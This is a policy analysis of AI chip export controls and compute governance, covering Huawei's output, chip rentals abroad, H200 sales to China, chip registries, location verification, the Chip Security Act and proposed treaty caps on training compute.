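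Epoch AI tracks the construction of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia from satellite images, which provides a physical check on these estimates. In November 2026 it put the site's capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing equipment, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, nearly twice what OpenAI's fleet needed at the end of 2025.

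Horinger is still large enough for a serious training run. If its chips matched H100 utilisation, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in 36 days, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than that. Huawei's software is immature, so the run would take longer, perhaps twice as long. A Chinese company could therefore still train one big model, but the shortage limits how many such runs China can do, and how many experiments and users its companies can support at the same time.

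### A lasting gap or a push towards independence

Supporters of the controls point to the gap in computing power, and estimates of its size agree fairly well. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* put Huawei at 5% of Nvidia's output in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, on assumptions it described as very generous to Huawei. One of these, that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, turned out to match Epoch AI's later estimate. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, Feith cited a lower figure, 1 to 2% of American output, and said executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had complained of too little computing power.

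These comparisons cover new production. The gap in installed chips is smaller, because China also has Nvidia chips that it bought legally or smuggled in. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* estimated in October 2025 that the United States had five times as much AI supercomputing capacity as China.

Critics say the controls have led China to learn to manage without American chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips already running popular models and starting to train new ones, while efficient open-weight models, which anyone can download, gain users abroad. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, the delivery company Meituan says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. A Huawei executive has claimed that Chinese chip firms have largely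 overcome the American restrictions (Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*), though Huawei has an interest in saying so. Brookings' *Ball game’s over* argues that trying to contain China is misguided and endangers the lead American companies still have.

The argument that export controls help China's chip industry is partly well founded. Epoch AI describes how the controls push more work onto Huawei's Ascend chips, which exposes faults in Huawei's software and gives the company a chance to fix them. Nvidia improved its own software in much the same way. CXMT's planned twentyfold increase in HBM is also much easier to justify to investors when its customers can't legally buy from Samsung.

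But progress on Chinese chips has been uneven. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and will use domestic ones at some extra cost when they have to. It is also unclear how much of China's drive for chip independence the controls caused. The Chinese government was already spending billions on its chip industry, and in 2026 it turned away American chips that Washington was willing to sell.

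The best Chinese open-weight models are only some months behind the American frontier, which critics treat as proof that the controls failed. A gap of months is about what a large compute gap should produce, however. Effective compute grows roughly 15-fold a year on the estimates used earlier. If both countries had equally good algorithms, a fivefold shortage of computing power would put China behind by

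ln 5 ÷ ln 15 = 1.61 ÷ 2.71 ≈ 0.6 years, or about seven months

A 25-fold shortage, the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's current output, would put Chinese laboratories about 14 months behind. This estimate is rough, and Chinese laboratories may well use compute more efficiently than American ones because they have had to. Still, it suggests that both sides can be right about the facts. The controls have made compute much scarcer in China, but when algorithms improve this fast, even a large shortage gives American laboratories a lead of about a year at most.

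### Renting chips abroad

Chinese models are also weak evidence of what Chinese chips can do, because some Chinese laboratories have been using Nvidia chips. UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in China*, citing TechCrunch, reports that leading laboratories had gained access outside China to Grace Blackwell systems, which the United States doesn't allow them to buy.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains how it became common for Chinese companies to rent AI chips abroad. An October 2023 US rule banned exporting chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but left unclear whether renting out time on a chip counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of AI chips, and data centres there served Chinese customers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now maintains that such rentals were illegal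 all along, which the law firm Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes the gap explicitly. Anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Data centres that already provide such computing power have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

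A separate provision requires a licence for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, except those for American companies. The same rule formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and scores 16,000, so the threshold equals 750 H100s, or about four GB200 racks. A cluster of 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so the rule covers far more than frontier training. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold simply by dividing a customer's work among them.

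It is too early to see any effect on Chinese models. If they fall further behind during 2027, that would suggest the rented chips mattered a good deal. Enforcement will be harder than with exports, because a data centre can change its customers long after the chips arrive. The rule covers such changes, but it can't be enforced unless someone notices them.

### Selling Nvidia chips to China

While closing that route, the United States had partly reopened direct sales to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100, to approved Chinese customers. Under a rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026, the government would review licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

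The rule covers chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An H200 scores 16,000, the same as an H100. A GB200 GPU scores about 40,000, so China still cannot buy Blackwell or Rubin chips under the rule.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists several conditions that sellers also have to meet. Shipments to China can't exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, buyers have to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips. Because the chips enter the country for testing, a 25% import tariff applies to them. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that the tariff works as a 25% fee on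 exports.

The screening of buyers has drawn criticism. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*, citing the New York Times, reports that one approved company, New Matrix, is registered at an empty building and that its owners have ties to a firm under US restrictions.

The US cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent alone received approval for more than 400,000, but the Chinese government let in very few. AI Central describes a deadlock in which the US required the chips to stay in China, while China told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress that exports so far had been minimal (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and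 Tencent, in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November, Colette Kress said the company was no longer shipping them but gave no reason, according to *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* in The Straits Times. As of late 2026, H200 sales to China are legal with a licence but have stopped.

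Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. If that is right, those chips have two thirds as much computing power as Huawei will produce in 2026. But the report is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion, which would be $4,000 per chip, while an H100 server costs about $31,000 per GPU. Nvidia may not have booked most of the chips as sales, or Reuters's number may be much too high.

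### Whether those sales take chips from American buyers

*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (CNAS, May 2026) argues that every chip sent to China is one fewer for the United States and its allies. Even an old design like the H200 needs logic wafers, HBM and packaging, all of which were scarce. The January rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China won't divert foundry capacity from American customers, but CNAS doubts that anyone could credibly do so.

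The argument builds on work by the Institute for Progress, which sets out three conditions for such a loss. Chinese and American orders must share at least one input, that input must be scarce, and the products made with it must otherwise have gone to American customers. The first two conditions clearly held in 2026. CNAS gives an example of the third from March, when uncertainty about the rules had stalled H200 sales and Nvidia reportedly moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin, which American companies had already ordered.

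The example is good evidence that Nvidia treats the H200 and Rubin as competing uses of its supply, but TSMC can't directly swap production of one for the other, because it makes the H200 on a variant of N5 and Rubin on N3. The H200 competes most closely for supplies with Blackwell, which uses the same family of wafers.

An H200 has one large die and 141 gigabytes of HBM, while a B300 has two dies and 288 gigabytes, so making an H200 takes about half as much of each as making a B300. The B300 is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H200. If all 400,000 H200s approved for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had displaced B300s, other buyers would have lost 200,000 B300s, or 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 2% of Nvidia's output for 2026. China would have gained 400,000 H100-equivalents, equal to 45% of Huawei's output for that year.

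CNAS is probably right that chip sales to China take chips from American buyers, but the loss is small. The sales have a much larger effect on China's supply, which is a better argument against them for anyone who wants to keep the compute gap wide.

Nvidia had rejected this claim before CNAS made it, telling Reuters in December 2025 that licensed H200 sales to China would have no effect on its ability to supply American customers. Its later statements fit CNAS's view better. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on remote access could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion of data-centre revenue in 2027, but Kress said the backlog of orders for chips such as Vera Rubin meant total revenue would not be affected, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If other customers will buy every chip that Chinese customers can't, Nvidia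 must already have had more demand than it could supply.

As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang defended chip sales to China mainly by arguing that American companies should compete there, because keeping them out helps their Chinese rivals. CNAS replies that chips alone don't tie a customer to a supplier for long. The Chinese government has further weakened Huang's case by refusing to let in most of the H200s, since it would rather leave its companies short of computing power than have them rely on Nvidia.

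## Proposals to register chips and verify their use

An export licence specifies who may receive a chip, but gives officials little way to find out where the chip goes afterwards or what it computes. Researchers and legislators have therefore proposed a registry of owners, inspections to check what chips have trained, remote location checks, and features inside the chip that restrict its use. By December 2026, only the location checks were in commercial use, and the US Congress was close to requiring them, or an equivalent, for exported AI chips.

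### How a registry would work

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) outlines a chip registry as part of a larger plan for checking AI training. Records would begin at the foundry, where an international body would monitor the production lines, for example with cameras on the key machines. Each company that later handled the wafers and dies would be accountable for any that went missing. Once the dies were packaged into a finished accelerator, the registry would list its serial number and first owner. Owners would then report every chip that was resold, broken or scrapped. If an owner claimed to have lost a large number of chips, investigators would look into it.

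The foundry stage is fairly easy to monitor. In 2023 the world had fewer than two dozen plants that could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, and governments could spot a new one by tracking sales of lithography machines. The US foundry rule of January 2025 already requires foundries to pass on information about many of their customers every quarter, and a registry could build on these reports.

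Packaging is harder to monitor, partly because more companies do it and partly because of yield. Suppose a packager receives a million good dies, enough for 500,000 two-die GPUs, and 95% of the packages work. By reporting a yield of 93%, the packager could hide 10,000 working GPUs. If they were as fast as Blackwell GPUs, they would equal 25,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in under four months. Outsiders rarely know the true yield, so they could not tell the false report from an ordinary drop in yield. The registry would have to count rejected packages as well as working ones, and somebody would have to witness the destruction of the rejects.

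After the sale, the records depend mostly on what owners report. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. Some chip companies used to have employees follow a shipment from the factory to its destination and account for every crate, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, but that is too expensive for millions of chips.

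A shell company could also give the registry an accurate list of serial numbers for chips it had already sent to China. When TSMC made the dies that ended up in Huawei's accelerators, a registry would have listed Sophgo as the customer, which would have helped only if someone had then gone to look for the chips.

### Inspecting chips for traces of training

Finding a chip where it should be doesn't reveal what it has been doing. Shavit's plan deals with this in four steps:

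1. At random moments, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, pauses the chip and copies the part of the model held in its memory. It then saves a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the original.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings and regular copies of the whole model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from the registry. They check each serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the saved fingerprints.
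4. The developer shows which transcript produced each fingerprint, and the inspectors repeat a few short stretches of the training to see whether they get the same result.

The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when the copy was due could load a fake model just beforehand. To protect trade secrets, the inspectors would run their checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, without seeing the data or the model. They would learn whether the training run complied with the rules, which might limit its total FLOP or forbid certain kinds of training data.

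Inspectors wouldn't need to visit many chips. Suppose a forbidden run used 10% of an owner's chips, and every chip in it kept a trace. Each random inspection then has a 90% chance of missing the run, so

chance of finding it with 22 inspections = 1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 90%

The number of inspections depends on the run's share of the chips and hardly at all on how many chips the owner has:

| Share of chips used in the run | Inspections for a 90% chance | Inspections for a 99% chance |
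|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

Shavit's full formula accounts for chips that took part in a run but saved no snapshots. If chips save one snapshot every ten days on average, about 5% would have none after a month, which raises the number of inspections needed from 22 to 24. A snapshot from early in a run also can't prove that the run exceeded the legal limit, because the developer might have stopped before reaching it. The guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice the limit, though inspectors could compensate by setting their threshold at half the legal limit.

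If several owners each lent a few chips to a secret run, inspectors would have to treat all the world's chips as one pool. Shavit calculated that catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

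A higher threshold would require far fewer inspections. A training run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days uses about 29,000 H100s, or 0.15% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025. By the same method, about 6,000 inspections a year would probably find it, and six people could do them.

The workload would grow quickly, however, if the aim were to catch any model above a fixed level of capability. The world's stock of computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. Together, these trends shrink the share of the stock needed to train such a model by a factor of about 16 each year. The number of inspectors needed would rise from six to about 95 after one year and nearly 1,500 after two. Inspection by sampling is therefore much better suited to detecting the largest runs of the day than to preventing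 developers from reproducing an older capability.

The proof is less certain. Researchers had already found ways to fake the transcripts in earlier schemes of this kind. Shavit needs a stronger version, because a government that wanted to cheat would know the real transcript and might spend more computing power on the forgery than on the original run. Shavit left this as an open problem. One partial defence is to make developers register their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know which moment the chip will record. This is harder to do for reinforcement learning, which has become far more important since 2023, because the model produces much of its training data during training.

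Snapshots also can't reliably separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit would exempt some chips for that reason, so the guarantee would cover only the chips that owners agreed to have monitored.

### Finding a chip by signal delay

Checking a location remotely is much simpler than proving what a chip has trained. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a message to the chip, which answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The server measures how long the answer takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains:

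maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Kuala Lumpur queries a chip and gets an answer 5 milliseconds later, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 750 kilometres. Guangzhou is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer through fibre. A smuggler can only delay the answer, which makes the chip look farther away than it is.

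In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, judges this method harder to fake than satellite positioning, though less precise. The best precision is about 20 miles (32 kilometres), according to CSET figures in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travels that far and back through fibre in a third of a millisecond, so a slightly indirect cable or a busy switch is enough to make the result less precise. The method can show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two data centres in the same city holds it.

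CSET compared five groups of methods: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation. It asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and the signal-delay method met all four criteria. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than the signal-delay method in any of them. CSET still recommends adding a small number of inspections, which makes sense because officials can use a suspicious delay only to decide where to look.

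A chip that stops responding is harder to interpret. It may be broken, in storage, on a network with no outside connection, or in China. With a registry, officials would at least know which chips should respond, and if a thousand chips with the same owner stopped responding, that would be a useful lead. The method would fail badly if someone extracted the secret key from a chip, since another machine in the approved country could then respond in its place.

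Even an accurate location does not show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Officials need customer records to distinguish between the two, and the November 2026 US rule on remote access depends on the same kind of information.

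### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

The Chip Security Act, which members of both US parties introduced in May 2025, would make such checks a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him, in effect, that of course the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview, adds that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm it.

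The bill's prospects improved late in the year. By early November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Foster said support grew because of the investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia suspected of smuggling chips to China. Megaspeed says it obeys export law. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to put the act in the final defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet published or passed the final bill, but it has passed an annual defence bill every year for more than half a century.

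The version that a House committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department can choose among several kinds, including signal-delay checks and periodic audits. The mechanism must be feasible on the day the act becomes law, so it will probably rely on software and inspections rather than new circuits. A year looks realistic for those. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a range of methods that governments could introduce in about that time.

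In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could move chips before the auditors came. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, because the sampling calculation works only if the owner can't predict which chips the inspectors will choose.

Nvidia has built software that can do part of this verification. Nvidia presented it in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring the health of GPUs. The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, can estimate a chip's location from the delay in communication between the chip and Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as websites can guess a visitor's location from an IP address, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*.

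Nvidia has gradually made the tool less optional. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, in early November 2026 it began to require enrolment from cloud companies in the region that wanted official partner status. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all neoclouds (specialised AI cloud companies) outside the United States, so that they could prove the identity and location of their chips in government audits. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, presented this as a way to fight smuggling. The announcement makes it hard to keep arguing that location checks are infeasible.

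Fleet Intelligence so far monitors just over 100,000 GPUs, while Nvidia sold about 14 times as many Blackwells in the nine months to June 2025 alone. Nvidia has given no start date for the new requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties. The customer installs the software, so a smuggler can leave it out.

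The tool also does less on older chips. Nvidia supports Hopper GPUs, but offers the cryptographic check of a chip's identity and firmware only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. This may be a choice about which products to support, since Transformer reports a successful demonstration of delay-based location on H100s.

### Features built into the chip

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip or its firmware that reports on or restricts the chip's use. Location checks are a mild example because they only report. In three reports from 2025, James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues propose a much stronger kind called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A second processor would sit with the accelerator inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, monitor the accelerator's work and apply rules that the parties could update later. For example, it might limit how much compute went into one model,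 or confirm how a developer had trained a model without revealing the model. The design would be open source so that rival governments could check it for hidden functions.

These mechanisms are at very different stages:

| Mechanism | What it does | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in identity and signed firmware | Shows that a chip is genuine and unmodified | Available on Blackwell and Rubin |
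| Location by signal delay | Limits how far away the chip can be | Available as software |
| Training snapshots | Leave evidence of what the chip trained | Research proposal with open problems |
| Tamper-proof limits on use | Stop the chip from doing forbidden work | Research proposal |

The hardest part is protecting the mechanism from the chip's owner, who can take the chip apart in private. Shavit writes that hardware-security specialists expect an attacker with unlimited physical access to defeat a chip's defences, so Shavit's proposal relies on inspectors to find the damage afterwards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill of that name, acknowledges that even tamper-proof location hardware would probably need significant research. A chip that also had to judge and block training runs would need more research.

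Production schedules add to the wait. TSMC says customers have to start working with the company two to three years before production, so a new circuit that governments agreed on in early 2027 would reach the market in 2029 or 2030. Adding it to a nearly finished design would be risky, since the late change to Blackwell's masks came with a delay of about three months. Firmware avoids most of this delay because a company can install it on existing chips that have the necessary security hardware. For chips that lack that hardware, Shavit suggests permanently pairing each one with a host processor that has it.

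Once a new feature is in production, it spreads quickly. If the world's stock of computing power grows by a factor of g each year and nobody retires old chips, then

share from chips under n years old = 1 − 1 ÷ g^n

| Yearly growth of the stock | Share with the feature after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 50% | 75% |
| 2.6-fold | 62% | 85% |
| 3.3-fold | 70% | 91% |

Actual sales in 2025 fit this pattern, as chips sold that year made up about 65% of the computing power sold up to then. Phones and cars take far longer to turn over.

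But the percentage doesn't show how much computing power the older chips still have. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, companies will have sold about 340 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. A feature that first shipped in 2029 would cover none of them, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days would need fewer than one in 10,000 of them. Fast turnover helps a government oversee the largest new clusters, but it does much less to stop a secret training run of a fixed size. Each year of delay in shipping the feature multiplies the number of chips without it.

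### Security, privacy and lost sales

Nvidia's main public objection has been about security. It says its GPUs have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them, because an attacker might learn to use them. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* responds that the act explicitly forbids such mechanisms, but the passage it quotes says only that the act may not be read as requiring them. Still, a location check cannot switch a chip off, so it is less dangerous than a kill switch.

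The objection would be stronger against Foster's next bill. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), he plans to propose in 2027 that advanced chips check for a valid licence before they connect. Anyone who controlled or stole the licensing keys could then disable a customer's data centre. Foreign governments would have good reason to worry about that even if the system worked as designed.

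According to the Center for AI Safety, supporters respond to privacy concerns by saying that companies would prove where their own chips are, instead of the government tracking them, and that sites without an internet connection could have audits. That is a reasonable reply for location checks, but training inspections would be far more intrusive, and their privacy depends on whether both sides can trust the isolated cluster. Shavit also warns that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% overhead.

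In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman supports the commercial argument with a precedent from 1998, when he voted to put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. He warns that the same could happen with AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

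For now the comparison is weak, because buyers have few alternatives. Huawei is short of memory and makes only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Nvidia already has more orders than it can fill, so a customer that refused a chip with location checks would probably lose its place in the queue to one that accepted. The risk of lost sales will grow if supply catches up with demand, and it would be greater for chips that a foreign government could disable than for chips that only report their location.

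Chips made outside the system are a more serious problem for verification than for sales. TSMC can't register what SMIC produces, and the United States can't legally force a Chinese data centre to admit inspectors. Huawei's expected output for 2026 equals about 880,000 H100s, enough on paper for 30 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each, though its weaker software would reduce that number. A registry limited to American designs could still help catch smugglers, but showing that nobody anywhere was training a forbidden model would require China's cooperation, probably through a treaty that gave both sides the right to inspect.

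## Proposals to cap chip output or training compute

Registries and inspections help a government monitor chips, but to slow AI it also needs a limit to enforce. Some proposals would limit supply by capping or halting new chip production, or by moving existing chips into monitored sites. Others would limit the FLOP that developers may use to train one model. No major government has imposed either kind of limit yet. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 contain compute thresholds, but developers that cross them take on extra duties and may continue training.

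### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains the full text of a possible treaty. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They expect the halt to last until researchers know how to make such systems safe, which could take decades. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would run the agreement, and either member could veto a decision.

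| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

These limits are severe. By the estimate given earlier, GPT-4 took more than 20 times the maximum in 2023.

The rules on chips are even stricter. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. A single GB200 rack exceeds that threshold. Countries would have to update their lists of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. They would also have to treat a broken chip as working until officials certified its destruction, which would make it harder to hide working chips among broken ones.

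Smaller clusters could stay where they are because they are too slow for large training runs. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s take about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and about five years to perform 10^24.

Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips but letting existing ones keep running so that people can go on using today's AI. They acknowledge that this leaves little time to react if a country withdraws. A site with 300,000 H100-equivalents, about the size of xAI's Colossus 1, would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in under two and a half hours and reach 10^26 FLOP in ten days. If countries dismantled both the chips and the factories, Scher and colleagues think rebuilding them might take a decade or more.

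Better algorithms would also weaken the limit. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then

years until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 10^26 today = ln 100 ÷ ln g

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, so a hundredfold fall would take 4.2 years. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would take 2.6 years. The draft therefore bans research that advances frontier AI, and its inspectors would check that medium-sized runs use only approved methods. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The ban would also be hard to police, because finding out what thousands of researchers were working on would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

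### Who would have to agree to a production cap

A cap on chip production would need agreement from fewer countries than a worldwide ban on large training runs. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes starting with the countries that host advanced chipmaking. They would set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, agree on computation limits, and deny high-end hardware to countries that stayed out. The agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved.

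| Place | What it contributes | What its refusal would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Most advanced logic and packaging | The cap would fail |
| United States | Chip designs, Micron's memory, export law that reaches foreign factories | The cap would lose its main means of enforcement |
| South Korea | Most HBM, and Samsung's foundry | A rival supply chain could get memory |
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | New factories could open outside the cap |
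| Japan | Chipmaking tools and materials, and a TSMC plant due to make N3 chips in 2028 | New factories could get tools and materials |
| China | SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker CXMT | A small but growing supply would escape |

Taiwan and the United States could cap most of the world's AI chip output by themselves, at least for a few years. South Korean memory is of little use for AI without TSMC's dies. Other governments matter more for keeping a cap in place than for imposing one, because high prices would encourage somebody to build a second supply chain.

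A formal treaty is awkward because China would not accept Taiwan as a party. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear energy. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

China's refusal to join a cap would take time to matter. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is about 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. If a cap froze Nvidia's output at its 2026 level and Huawei's grew 2.5-fold a year, Huawei would need about three and a half years to catch up. Shortages of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) make such fast growth unlikely, but a cap meant to last for decades would need China to take part.

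### What officials would count

Wafers are the easiest to count because so few plants make them. But chip designers keep getting more computing power from each wafer. The computing power of Broadcom's TPUs, for instance, rose by about a fifth per chip between the second and third quarters of 2026, and a limit on the number of chips would not have accounted for that gain.

A cap would therefore have to count chips multiplied by their speed. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and an agency could give each producer a yearly quota in that unit. The agency would also have to track memory, because under a cap on arithmetic alone, designers would presumably add memory and faster links. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 around the limits in the first export rule in a similar way. The draft agreement guards against this by also applying its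 16-chip limit to total memory, at 1,280 gigabytes.

The packaging line is probably the best place to count, for the same reason that American export rules already rely on packagers' attestations.

Officials would also need to define an AI chip. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no sharp line, because gaming graphics cards can do the same arithmetic. Sastry and colleagues recommend limiting compute governance to AI chips. This would spare ordinary consumers but leave a loophole that would widen as hardware improved.

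### How long existing chips would last

Stopping production would leave a huge stock in use. Extending Epoch AI's sales figures at 2.5-fold growth a year gives these totals, in millions of H100-equivalents sold:

| End of year | Sales keep growing | Sales frozen at the 2026 level | Production stops after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| 2027 | 135 | 86 | 53 |
| 2028 | 340 | 119 | 53 |

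The 53 million H100-equivalents could support about 1,800 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. The number of working chips would fall slowly as they wore out. If a tenth failed each year, a hypothetical rate, 18 million H100-equivalents would still work after a decade, nearly as many as companies had sold in total by the end of 2025.

So even a complete halt would slow training without stopping it. After two years, the world would have less than a sixth of the computing power it would otherwise have. Like the two-year slip in deliveries considered earlier, this would set the frontier back by about 8 to 16 months, depending on how much of algorithmic progress depends on new chips. If none of that progress depends on new chips, freezing sales at the 2026 level would set the frontier back by about 5 months.

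A cap alone can't produce a long pause. As Scher and colleagues argue, governments would also have to control the chips already sold.

### How a cap differs from an accidental shortage

A cap would raise prices and favour the richest buyers, as a shortage does. In 2026 small developers found everything booked, while Nvidia and the largest cloud companies reserved memory and wafers years ahead. To prevent a cap from having the same effect, a government would have to ration chips or reserve some for universities and safety research. Otherwise a cap meant to restrain the leading laboratories could protect them from smaller rivals.

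Suppliers might profit from a cap on chip output. SK Hynix earned an operating margin of 80% when memory was scarce, and a permanent limit on output would give every chipmaker some of that pricing power. Governments could take the extra profit by auctioning production permits. But TSMC would be left with factories built for much higher output, and its customers would have less computing power to sell.

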